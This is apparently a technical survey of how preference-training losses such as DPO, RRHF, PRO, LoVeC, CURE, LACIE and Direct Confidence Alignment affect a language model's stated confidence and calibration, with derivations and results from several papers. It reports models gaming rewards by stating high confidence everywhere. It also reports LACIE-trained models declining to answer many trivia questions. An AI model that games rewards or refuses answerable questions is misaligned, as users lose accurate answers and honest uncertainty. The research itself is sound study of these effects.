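Training multiplies the odds of stating the higher number by the odds that the answer is correct, raised to the power 1/β. When q is 0.7 and β is 0.1, this factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,780. A student that initially stated 70% and 90% equally often would end up stating 90% in 99.98% of cases, and one that initially stated 90% only 1% of the time would end up stating it 98% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 23 million.

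If 50% were added as a third level and the loss included all three pairs, a student that initially stated each level equally often would end up stating 90% about 320 times as often as 70%.

The ranking data do contain the success rate q, since it is the share of comparisons that the higher number wins. If β is 1 and the student starts out equally likely to state 70% or 90%, it would learn to state 90% on 70% of occasions. Its token probability for "90%" would then equal the success rate, but a reader who sees one answer would still see either 70% or 90%, chosen partly at random.

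Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe a closely related effect, which they call preference collapse, in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model trained on their choices often gives the preferred response more than 70% of the two responses' combined probability. For a student that starts with equal probability on both responses and q above one half, the DPO formula predicts this whenever β is below 1.

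Other losses are minimized at different odds. The table gives the odds of stating the higher number at the minimum of each ranking term, assuming that DPO starts from even odds and that both numbers have the same number of tokens. It omits the additional terms for imitation or for staying close to good text.

| Ranking term | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
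| Hinge with a margin of 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| PRO, ten-token answer | 58 | 4,780 | 3.5 billion |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 58 | 4,780 | 3.5 billion |

RRHF penalises the student for favouring the higher number when the answer is wrong and for favouring the lower number when it is correct. The student can avoid both penalties only by making the two numbers equally likely, whatever q is. The hinge with a margin pushes the more frequent winner ahead only until it leads by the margin, so success rates of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same result. PRO has no β, but the answer's length takes the place of 1/β, so a ten-token answer gives the same result as DPO with β at 0.1.

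None of the four makes 70% the preferred number when q is 0.7. To recover the missing scale, the developer has to change what the judge compares, how much each comparison counts, or how the resulting order is processed afterwards. The arguments for these changes are also derivations and have their own assumptions.

### Ranking by an estimated success rate

The judge could rank stated confidences by their distance from an estimated success rate instead of from the outcome of one answer. If the student answers a question 50 times, as in Miao and Ungar's experiment, and gets it right 35 times, the estimate is 70%, so the judge ranks a stated confidence of 70% above both 60% and 90%.

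Uncertainty in the estimate affects some rankings. Suppose the true success rate is 0.7 and the judge compares 70% with 90%. It chooses 90% only if the estimate is above the midpoint, 0.8. With 50 samples, this happens about 4% of the time, and another 4% of comparisons are ties. With ten samples, the judge chooses 90% in 15% of comparisons, and 23% are ties. In the extreme case of one sample, where the judge relies on a single outcome, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and the judge chooses 90% in 70% of comparisons.

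In general, a loss such as DPO pushes the student towards the confidence level closest to the median of the estimates. With many estimates, each based on 50 samples, that median is close to the true rate q, but when each estimate is a single outcome, the median is 1 whenever q is above one half.

Repeated sampling can fail when a student makes the same mistake every time. Suppose it answers 100 obscure questions, always getting the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong, and can't tell which are which. Its calibrated confidence is 70% on each question. But sampling any one question 50 times gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%, so the rankings again favour the highest number. The judge would have to average over the whole group, so the developer needs a way to identify questions that look equally reliable to the student.

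The method therefore works best where the student's answers vary between attempts, as they may on hard mathematics problems. It also takes a lot of compute, since every estimate needs many answers. And once the developer has a numerical estimate for every question, there may be little reason for the judge to turn the estimates into an order.

### Weighting pairs by the Brier difference

A developer can keep judging single outcomes but weight each pair by the difference between its two Brier scores. At q = 0.7, a win for 90% over 70% has a weight of 0.08 and a loss has a weight of 0.32. The expected weight is 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056 in favour of 90% and 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.096 in favour of 70%, so training now favours 70%.

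To see why this works for any two levels, let a be the lower number, b the higher one and m their midpoint. A correct answer gives the pair a weight of 2(b − a)(1 − m), and a wrong answer gives it a weight of 2(b − a)m. The expected weight in favour of the higher number, minus the expected weight in favour of the lower one, is

2(b − a)[q(1 − m) − (1 − q)m] = 2(b − a)(q − m).

The result is positive only if q is above the midpoint, which means that the pair favours whichever number is closer to the success rate. With these weights, DPO multiplies the odds of the higher number by

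[q(1 − m) / ((1 − q)m)]^(1/β).

If the student starts with no preference between stating 70% and 90%, then at β = 0.1 it ends up stating 70% about 220 times as often as 90%.

LiPO-λ, the loss from Liu and colleagues, already multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight, so the change is small in practice. A developer can also avoid weights by discarding some of the data. In the example, keeping every comparison where the answer was wrong and a quarter of those where it was correct has the same effect as the weights 0.32 and 0.08. Out of 100 comparisons, about 47 remain, and 70% confidence wins 63% of them. The loss can then be ordinary DPO, although the numerical scores have determined which pairs remain.

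The guarantee applies to each pair alone, and the pairs can conflict when the student chooses among more than two levels. Suppose the levels are 0%, 60% and 70%, and q is 0.66. The closest level is 70%. But the pairs that include 0% have by far the largest weights, and the weighted odds of being preferred to 0% are 4.5 to 1 for 60% and only 3.6 to 1 for 70%. If the loss includes all three pairs, β is 0.1 and the levels start out equally likely, the trained student chooses the 60% level more than four times as often as the 70% level.

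Comparing only neighbouring levels removes the conflict. The student can then fit every pair exactly, and its preference rises with each step up the scale until the next midpoint is above q. It therefore most often states the level nearest its success rate.

### Comparing the answer with a lottery

A judge can also recover the scale without scores by comparing the student's answer with a lottery that wins with a known probability t. The student ends its response by either relying on its answer or choosing the lottery. The judge then checks the answer and draws the lottery. If only one succeeds, the response that chose it ranks first. If both succeed or both fail, the judge records a tie and leaves the pair out.

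The probability that only the answer succeeds is q(1 − t), and the probability that only the lottery succeeds is (1 − q)t. The answer is therefore more likely to win a decided comparison only if q is greater than t. At q = 0.7, the answer loses 63% of the decided comparisons with an 80% lottery and wins 61% of those with a 60% lottery. Training against many lotteries teaches the student the value of t at which to switch between the answer and the lottery, and that value is its confidence.

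These odds have the same form as those for a weighted pair, with t in place of the midpoint, because the lottery is a way of weighting comparisons. A higher t makes a correct answer less likely to beat the lottery and a wrong answer more likely to lose to it.

A lottery can also decide between two stated percentages. Stating 70% commits the student to relying on its answer if the lottery's chance of winning, t, is below 70%, and to taking the lottery if t is above 70%. If t is 80%, a student that states 90% relies on the answer and a student that states 70% takes the lottery, so the judge can rank the two statements by their outcomes. If t is 50%, both rely on the answer and the result is a tie. When the judge draws t at random from the whole range, only about 8% of comparisons between 70% and 90% produce a winner. Drawing t only from between those two levels raises this to 38%.

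A result in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) shows why one lottery isn't enough. It concerns the loss from decisions that depend only on whether a probability is above a fixed threshold. This loss is a proper scoring rule, since stating the true probability is never worse than stating another. But it isn't strictly proper, because every other probability on the same side of the threshold does equally well. A weighted mixture of these losses over all thresholds gives the Brier score, for which only the true probability is best.

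The lottery comparison assumes that the draw is independent of the answer, that the student takes the stated chance into account, and that the judge ranks by what actually happened. If the judge instead ranks by how wise each decision seems, its preferences can depend on its own assessment of the answer, and the formula no longer applies.

### Ranking different questions by confidence

All the comparisons so far involve one question at a time. Another approach is to compare confidence across questions and then use labelled data to convert the resulting order into probabilities.

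In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) test the first step without any training. They show a model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly. Each question goes through up to 15 comparisons. They then turn the results into a score for each question, using rating systems like those for chess players, where beating a strong opponent counts for more.

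The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice datasets. Their main measure was selective accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 76.2% when the model stated its confidence directly and 82.3% when it compared questions. Across all five models, comparison gained 3.5 points over direct statements and 1.7 points over a method that combines confidences from repeated answers, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did very slightly worse than with the latter method.

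Much of the information came from seeing the answers. When GPT-4o saw only the questions and judged which was harder, its selective accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Asking it to reason before choosing made the result slightly worse, because it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both options.

People also tend to compare more reliably than they score. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks in which they either wrote numbers or compared pairs of items. Comparisons had fewer errors in every task. For distances between cities, workers who compared two distances chose wrongly 17% of the time. Workers who estimated each distance separately put the two in the wrong order 46% of the time and took more than three times as long.

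However, in the models that Shah and colleagues use, adding the same amount to every item's score leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. If the scores are log-odds of being correct, for example, adding 1.79 raises 60% to 90% and 30% to 72%. The comparisons would therefore be the same for a calibrated student and a badly overconfident one.

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale their scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled scores aren't probabilities, since a set of easy questions and a set of very hard ones would both have scores running from 0 to 1. The rescaling doesn't affect selective accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores.

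Labelled answers can supply the scale that a ranking lacks. Isotonic regression uses them to find the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as confidence rises, usually with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The algorithm starts by giving each correct answer a probability of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one up the ranking, it pools the answers involved and gives them all their average probability, repeating until no decreases remain.

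Suppose ten answers, ranked from least to most confident, are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right and right. The algorithm gives the lowest answer 0%, the next three 33%, the three after those 67% and the top three 100%. The Brier score on these ten answers is 0.13, compared with 0.24 for stating 60% every time. Ten labels are far too few to justify claims of 0% or 100% on new questions.

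Brümmer and du Preez prove that the algorithm's output is optimal on the labelled data for every scoring rule in a broad family that includes the Brier and logarithmic scores. They also note that only the order of the original scores matters. An order is therefore enough to produce calibrated probabilities if outcomes are also available. The method assumes that the labelled questions resemble those the student will face later. If the new questions are harder, the map will produce overconfident probabilities. The output is also optimal only among maps that preserve the order, so a poor ranking limits the result.

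The probabilities come from a table outside the student that converts scores into percentages. Training the student to write those percentages itself would require numerical targets. Standard DPO also cannot train directly on comparisons between questions, because its normalizing constant Z cancels only for responses to the same prompt. Putting both questions in one prompt avoids this problem, but the student then learns to compare questions rather than to state a percentage for each.

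### What preference training does to token probabilities

Experiments on preference training offer some indirect evidence about the sharpening that the DPO formula predicts, because they measure token probabilities rather than stated confidence. If training sharpens the student's choice among percentages, the student will write the same percentage almost every time, but a sharper choice among answers can leave the percentage that follows unchanged.

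*Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (Han, Wu and Huang, 2026) shows most clearly that a model can learn an order without the probabilities behind it. At each position in the student model's own text, a stronger model ranks its eight most likely next tokens, and the student learns that order. The loss is the same whether the stronger model gives its top two tokens 90% and 5% or 48% and 47%.

Han and colleagues compared training the student on only the order of the teacher's probabilities with training it to match the probabilities themselves. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 40.7% for the order and 38.1% for the probabilities. During training, the order-only student moved further from the teacher's probabilities but reproduced its ranking more faithfully. Losing the probabilities did not hurt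 mathematical accuracy and may have helped it, but it would be a problem for calibration, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

The order-only student also spread its probability over more tokens than the student trained to match probabilities, so training on an order doesn't always give sharper probabilities. Ranking tokens differs from ranking confidence levels, though, because the teacher's order at a given position is fixed, while the order of two confidence levels reverses depending on whether the answer is right or wrong.

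Published preference-trained models are often overconfident. Xiao and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, used the probabilities of the option letters as confidence, and found ECEs of 14 to 20 points. But these models differ from their earlier versions in many ways, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the error DPO caused.

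*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways: by imitating correct responses, with DPO, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer for doing better than others to the same question. In classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. In the other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". They averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

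| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO made discrimination worse, as Xie and colleagues expected, but it improved ECE. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 after DPO even though accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 53.3%. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so these results don't show what DPO would do to a well-calibrated model.

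The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. In the starting model, confidence stayed near zero while accuracy was low and then jumped close to one. Less than 6% of its TriviaQA answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9. After training with DPO or GRPO, the jump occurred where accuracy was near 50%, which is very close to the threshold result. The training data included the "Is this answer correct?" questions, and if the preference pairs put the right verdict first, "Yes" would win a share q of the comparisons, just as the higher percentage does. The match is suggestive at most, because the experiment wasn't designed to test the formula and GRPO doesn't use preference pairs.

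Imitation did much better with the same information. A student that learns to copy "Yes" after correct answers and "No" after wrong ones has the lowest loss when its probability of "Yes" equals the success rate. Xiao and colleagues also improved calibration by imitation. They trained their four models to write the correct option letter for 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and ECE fell to between 2 and 7 points while accuracy rose slightly. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, left an ECE of 6 to 11 points. When they trained a model on a calibration term alone, its ECE came close to zero but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

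However, imitation doesn't always produce calibrated probabilities. In *CATTO*, Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) trained the same size of Qwen3 model to imitate reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, on five datasets. The trained model's ECE was 22 to 28 points. One likely reason is that the model reasons before it writes the label, and by then the reasoning has almost determined the label. Adding DPO changed ECE by between −2.3 and +1.6 points, so most of the error was present before preference training. DPO had a larger effect when the model was trained on one dataset and tested on others. It raised ECE by up to 5.9 points in those tests, though it lowered ECE slightly on one dataset.

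CATTO is the researchers' own method, which adds a calibration term to the DPO loss. If z is the chance that a predicted token is correct and c is its probability, the term is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c.

Parikh and colleagues present the expression as a way to make c match z, but it is the expected absolute difference between confidence and outcome. For a fixed z, the c that minimizes it therefore depends only on whether z is above or below one half, as it does with a judge's ranking.

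In practice, the method still reduced ECE by 2 to 8 points compared with DPO alone, leaving it between 15 and 26 points. The method replaces the unobservable z with an estimate based on how far the correct token leads or trails its strongest competitor. When the correct token trails, the term lowers confidence, which probably explains much of the improvement in a model that starts out overconfident. A loss with its minimum in the wrong place can evidently improve calibration for a while, and a ranking loss applied to stated confidence could too, if training stops early enough.

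## Experiments that train stated confidence with preference pairs

At least four papers use DPO or a close variant to train how a model expresses confidence. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) and *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) compare versions of a text that make the same factual claims with different confidence. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa et al., 2025) does too, but trains stated confidence to match the student's token probability instead of its accuracy. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares whole responses by whether a reader would believe them.

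| Method | What differs within a pair | What decides the order | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoVeC | A score after each sentence | GPT-4o's fact-check, with search results | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B |
| *Think Through Uncertainty* | A score for each claim, and the reasoning behind it | An automatic fact-checking tool | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B |
| Direct Confidence Alignment | A percentage | The student's own token probability | Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B |
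| LACIE | The whole response | Known answers and a listener model | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |

### Changing only the confidence

A student trained with LoVeC writes a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and gives a confidence score after each sentence, as a whole number from 0 to 10. Each preference pair starts with a paragraph that the untrained student writes without scores. GPT-4o checks each sentence against search results and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10. The preferred response uses these ratings as the confidence scores. The rejected response contains the same sentences, each with a random score that differs from GPT-4o's rating.

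One sentence in the study wrongly describes MiniGPT4 as a lightweight variant of GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4o rates it 2 and the random score is 9. Suppose also that before DPO the student would write "2" after this sentence with probability 0.10 and "9" with probability 0.40. The sentence is the same in both responses, so its probability cancels, and the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues becomes

L = −log σ(β log[s(2)/0.10] − β log[s(9)/0.40]),

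where s(k) is the student's current probability of writing k. The loss starts at 0.693. Its gradient raises the logit of "2", which is the raw value behind the token's probability, and lowers the logit of "9" by the same amount. Suppose that after several steps the first logit has risen by 2 and the second has fallen by 2. This multiplies the weight of "2" by e², or about 7.4, and divides the weight of "9" by the same number. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the result is:

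| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "2" | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| "9" | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| All others together | 0.50 | 0.39 |

With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.513. The probabilities of the other scores have all shrunk by the same proportion, so "3" is no more likely relative to "8" than before, although "3" is much closer to the rating. More pairs for this sentence would not change that, because the rejected score is picked at random and "3" is rejected in favor of "2" as often as "8" is.

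For responses of one sentence, the DPO formula also shows where training settles. Take a group of sentences that look equally reliable to the student, and let w(k) be the share that GPT-4o rates k. Between any two scores j and k, the pairs favour j in the ratio w(j) to w(k). At the minimum of the loss,

s(k) is proportional to s₀(k) × w(k)^(1/β),

where s₀ is the probability before DPO. Training therefore favours the most common rating in the group, not the average. If GPT-4o gives 60% of the sentences a 10 and the rest a 2, the average is 6.8, but the student learns to write 10. When the only ratings are 0 and 10, this is the 50% threshold again.

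A student that imitated GPT-4o's ratings perfectly and always wrote the most likely number would also write 10. So in theory DPO has no advantage over imitation here, but in practice it did much better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues first taught the student the format by training it to imitate the preferred responses for one pass through the data. They then trained it for a second pass with more imitation, DPO or GRPO. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B scored fixed paragraphs on new subjects from the training dataset and on PopQA, a dataset it had not trained on. Because the ratings are graded, the researchers measured calibration with a version of ECE for graded outcomes and discrimination with rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the orders match exactly.

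| Student | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation | ECE, PopQA | Brier score, PopQA | Rank correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.09 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.05 |
| Imitation | 0.152 | 0.091 | 0.51 | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.57 | 0.062 | 0.113 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence clearly became more informative after training. Imitation accounts for most of the gain in discrimination, and DPO for most of the gain in calibration. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model learns too little from bad examples through imitation. The text's average accuracy rating hardly changed, from 0.72 before training to 0.74 after DPO, and the paragraphs stayed the same length.

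Calibration did not always carry over to other datasets. After DPO, Gemma 2 9B had an ECE of 0.013 on new subjects from the training dataset, but 0.132 on PopQA.

The student also learned more about the number scale than the pairs seem to teach. After the false sentence about MiniGPT4, the DPO student's most likely scores were 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in that order, while the imitating student's were 0, 10, 1, 4 and 2. Similar sentences probably receive similar ratings, so "3" is preferred in some pairs where "2" isn't. This is a single example, but it suggests that the student can learn part of the scale that a ranking loss doesn't account for.

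The table does not compare DPO and GRPO on equal terms. The DPO pairs came from GPT-4o, whereas GRPO used a frozen copy of the student as its fact-checker because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. When the researchers built the DPO pairs with the student's own fact-checks instead, DPO's ECE rose from 0.050 to 0.098, compared with 0.025 for GRPO. This was no better than imitating the same labels, which gave 0.090, although DPO still raised the rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.58. The quality of the fact-checker therefore mattered more for calibration than for discrimination. GRPO's ECE also varied with the reward, from 0.025 with a logarithmic reward to 0.087 with a squared one and 0.108 with one based on the absolute difference.

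On TriviaQA, a short-answer test that none of these students had trained on, the untrained student had an ECE of 0.693 and an AUROC of 0.50. Imitation cut ECE to 0.020, the lowest of any method in the comparison, but AUROC was only 0.56. The student had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but very little about which answers were right. DPO had a higher ECE, 0.069, but its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. Most readers would therefore be better off with the DPO student, even though ECE is the most common measure of calibration.

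LoVeC's scores are not quite probabilities, because GPT-4o's instructions define a rating of 4 to 6 as a mix of accurate and inaccurate information. A student's score of 5 may therefore mean that half the details in a sentence are right, rather than that the sentence has a 50% chance of being true. GPT-4o's ratings look reliable. On 312 sentences, their rank correlation with the average of two human checkers was 0.88, compared with 0.91 between the two humans.

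### Correcting the student's own confidence

LoVeC's rejected scores are random, so many are numbers the student would rarely write. Liu and Wang's method, CURE, uses the student's actual mistakes instead. It trains a student to reason about a question and then list separate factual claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The student writes four responses to each prompt. VeriScore, a fact-checking tool, compares the claims with evidence from the web, and the response with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected one. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, then rewrites that response's confidences and the reasoning behind them without changing the claims, and the result becomes the preferred response.

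The larger model is instructed to assign a confidence above 0.8 to supported claims, near 0 to unsupported claims, and about 0.5 to claims with inconclusive evidence. These targets reflect each claim's own outcome, not how often similar claims are right, so the 50% threshold applies here too.

CURE applies DPO after imitation training and a round of reinforcement learning that improves the format. The table isolates the DPO step for Llama 3.1 8B on FactBench, whose prompts tend to produce false claims, and Biography, whose prompts request descriptions of people.

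| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench, before DPO | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| FactBench, after DPO | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Biography, before DPO | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
| Biography, after DPO | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |

Discrimination improved on both sets, and on a third set, LongFact, AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.656. Calibration improved only on Biography. The threshold could explain the difference. About half the student's claims on Biography were wrong, so many groups of similar claims were probably wrong more often than right, and training on the pairs would have lowered its confidence in them. On FactBench most claims were right, so training would mainly have raised its confidence. Higher accuracy alone could also account for more than half of the fall in ECE on Biography.

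The rise in accuracy is surprising because both responses in a pair make the same claims. Liu and Wang infer that learning to match confidence to correctness also helps the student write true claims. But their system drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer. Better discrimination between true and false claims improves this filter, so the measured accuracy may have risen without the student producing better claims.

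Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight than ECE and the Brier score because a model can score well on both by always stating its average accuracy. That objection is weaker for the Brier score, which also improves when confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. On FactBench, confidence ranked the claims better but the Brier score got worse, so the stated values had probably become less accurate. A later stage that trains only the claims lowered ECE to 0.136 and the Brier score to 0.195, compared with 0.137 and 0.184 after the first imitation stage. Meanwhile, AUROC had risen from 0.563 to 0.667, so over the whole process confidence became more informative but no better calibrated on this test.

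The 50% threshold also applies to Xie and colleagues' experiment, because their pairs ranked the right verdict on an answer above the wrong one. They set β at 0.05, which makes the predicted sharpening very strong.

### Aiming at the token probability

Direct Confidence Alignment trains a student model to match its stated confidence to its token probabilities, without a judge or correct answers. The student answers a multiple-choice question with a letter and a percentage. The researchers create the preferred response by replacing the percentage with the student's token probability for that letter, and they use the original as the rejected response. If the student writes "B, 90%" but gives "B" a token probability of 0.62, then "B, 62%" is preferred to "B, 90%", whether or not B is right.

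Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues made 9,348 pairs from MMLU and CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset. They trained three students with IPO, a variant of DPO that they chose to avoid overfitting. The table shows the average gap between the stated percentage and the token probability, and the rank correlation between the two. Both measures are averaged over four datasets.

| Student | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
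|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The method worked only for Gemma, whose stated confidence and token probabilities were already mostly between 90% and 100%. The researchers suspect that training partly just reinforced this pattern. Mistral's stated confidence was 40–50% for most questions after training, while its token probabilities moved towards the top of the scale. Llama's stated confidence shifted to between 0 and 50%. For these two students, stated confidence fell but did not become a better guide to token probability.

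The way the researchers built the pairs may explain this. The rejected number is always one that the student wrote, and the student usually writes the same few percentages, so thousands of pairs lower the probability of those percentages. The preferred numbers vary from question to question, so fewer pairs raise the probability of any one number. The student can therefore reduce the loss by abandoning its usual percentages without learning which number to write for which question.

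Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues did not measure stated confidence against correctness. If they had used ECE alone, Mistral might have looked like a success, because after training its accuracy averaged about 46% over the four datasets, close to the percentage it stated for most questions.

Accuracy changed unpredictably, although the answer is the same within each pair. On OpenBookQA, a science test, Llama rose from 47% to 64%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, Mistral fell from 33% to 21%. Gemma barely changed. The researchers acknowledge that even perfect alignment would make stated confidence only as well calibrated as the token probability.

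### When the answers differ too

A judge that ranks sampled answers usually compares responses that differ in content as well as confidence, and the differences in content can hide the signal about confidence. Suppose response A makes ten claims, nine of them right, and states 95% confidence in each. Response B also makes ten claims, six of them right, and states 70% for the right ones and 40% for the wrong ones. Only B's confidence separates right claims from wrong ones, but A has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.12, because more of its claims are right. A judge that ranked the responses by Brier score would teach the student to state 95% for every claim.

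Liu and Wang observed something similar with GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt but uses numerical rewards. Their reward added a score for the correctness of the claims to a score for the accuracy of the confidence. On FactBench, AUROC rose only from 0.605 to 0.608 with four responses per prompt and to 0.620 with 16. After training, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9. As training made more of the claims correct, the model could easily earn reward by stating high confidence everywhere.

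Removing correctness from the reward improved ECE from 0.157 to 0.136 but left AUROC at 0.602, so confidence was closer to the right level but no better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones. On the same test, pairs with identical claims raised AUROC and left ECE unchanged. Liu and Wang argue that differences in content outweigh differences in confidence when GRPO compares whole responses. LoVeC's results suggest that this isn't inevitable, since its version of GRPO also scored whole paragraphs and improved both calibration and discrimination. Its logarithmic reward penalises confident errors much more heavily, which may partly explain the difference.

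Pairs that reward only correct answers can also make a student less likely to judge its own answers wrong. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work before DPO, and 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the kind of reasoning the pairs trained. One possible explanation in the study is that the model may have learned to overuse a label that marked the preferred training responses as correct. The drop doesn't prove that the model got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a model that flags fewer answers of every kind will also flag fewer errors.

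### Pairs based on a listener's reaction

LACIE ranks responses by their effect on a second model, the listener. The student answers a trivia question in one or two sentences. The listener receives the response with the answer blanked out and is told to accept it if it sounds confident. This prevents the listener from relying on its own knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that without this step, the listener accepted most responses when it was the same model as the student.

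Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for first place. Right answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last. In the tungsten example, if the listener accepts only the responses with 90% confidence, "tungsten, 90%" and "tantalum, 40%" tie for first, followed by "tungsten, 60%" and then "tantalum, 90%". A low-confidence wrong answer therefore ranks above a low-confidence right one, which is good for trust but can train the student to prefer a wrong answer.

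The researchers used Mistral 7B to generate ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and also used it as the listener. They set the cut-off for acceptance at 0.66, the listener's median probability of accepting a response. The ranking yields five kinds of pair, and the researchers used 2,757 of each. In three of the five kinds, only one response sounds confident, and the less confident response ranks higher in two of those three. A student could satisfy two thirds of the pairs in these three kinds by always sounding unsure, so a fall in average confidence would be weak evidence of better calibration.

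AUROC shows that the students learned more than that. The "correctness only" students in the table trained on pairs that ranked right answers above wrong ones, without regard to the listener. Confidence here is the listener's probability of accepting a response, not a percentage in the text. ECE leaves out responses without an answer.

| Student | Training | AUROC | ECE | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
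| Mistral 7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Mistral 7B | Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 33% |

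Preference pairs judged only on correctness raised AUROC by 4 to 12 points, so such a judge can evidently teach a student a little about how confident to sound. Including the listener's reaction raised AUROC by 15 to 27 points. On instruction-tuned versions of the same models, LACIE raised AUROC by 13 points on average.

The students may have learned to suit this particular listener, which scored both the training data and the results. A test with people makes this less likely. Five online workers accepted or rejected answers from Mistral before and after training, and the researchers excluded questions to which the workers knew the answer. Workers accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 after, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. This suggests that the wording had become more informative as well as more cautious. Of the four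 experiments, only this one measured the effect on people, and it used one student model and fewer than 80 questions for each version.

Some of this improvement came from refusing to answer. None of the training responses refused, yet after LACIE the students gave no answer to between a quarter and a third of questions. Mistral's overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was almost unchanged, at 60%. It tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. The untrained Mistral had been right on 33% of the questions that the trained version declined and on 62% of the others. Llama 3 70B's refusals replaced correct answers more often, as the untrained model had been right on 47% of the questions that the trained version declined.

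The training also carried over to TruthfulQA, where an automatic judge rated 55% of Mistral's answers truthful, up from 27% before training. The share it rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. Training on correctness-only pairs raised the truthful share to 39%.

Because the listener in LACIE responds to tone, training rewards tone as well as percentages. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained Mistral answered correctly, wrote "Confidence: 100%" and added "Duh". Its confident answers also contained more supporting detail. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't check whether the percentages in the text matched accuracy, so LACIE shows that preference pairs can teach a student when to sound sure, but not that they can teach it to write "70%" when it is right 70% of the time.

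### Ranking by a stronger model

A brief search found no experiment in which a stronger model directly ranks a student's answers, including their stated confidence, and the student trains on that ranking. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests only the judging. Five models compared answers that contained phrases of certainty or doubt, and tended to favour neutral wording over either. A later section covers calibrated reward modelling and CDPO, which try to correct such biases.

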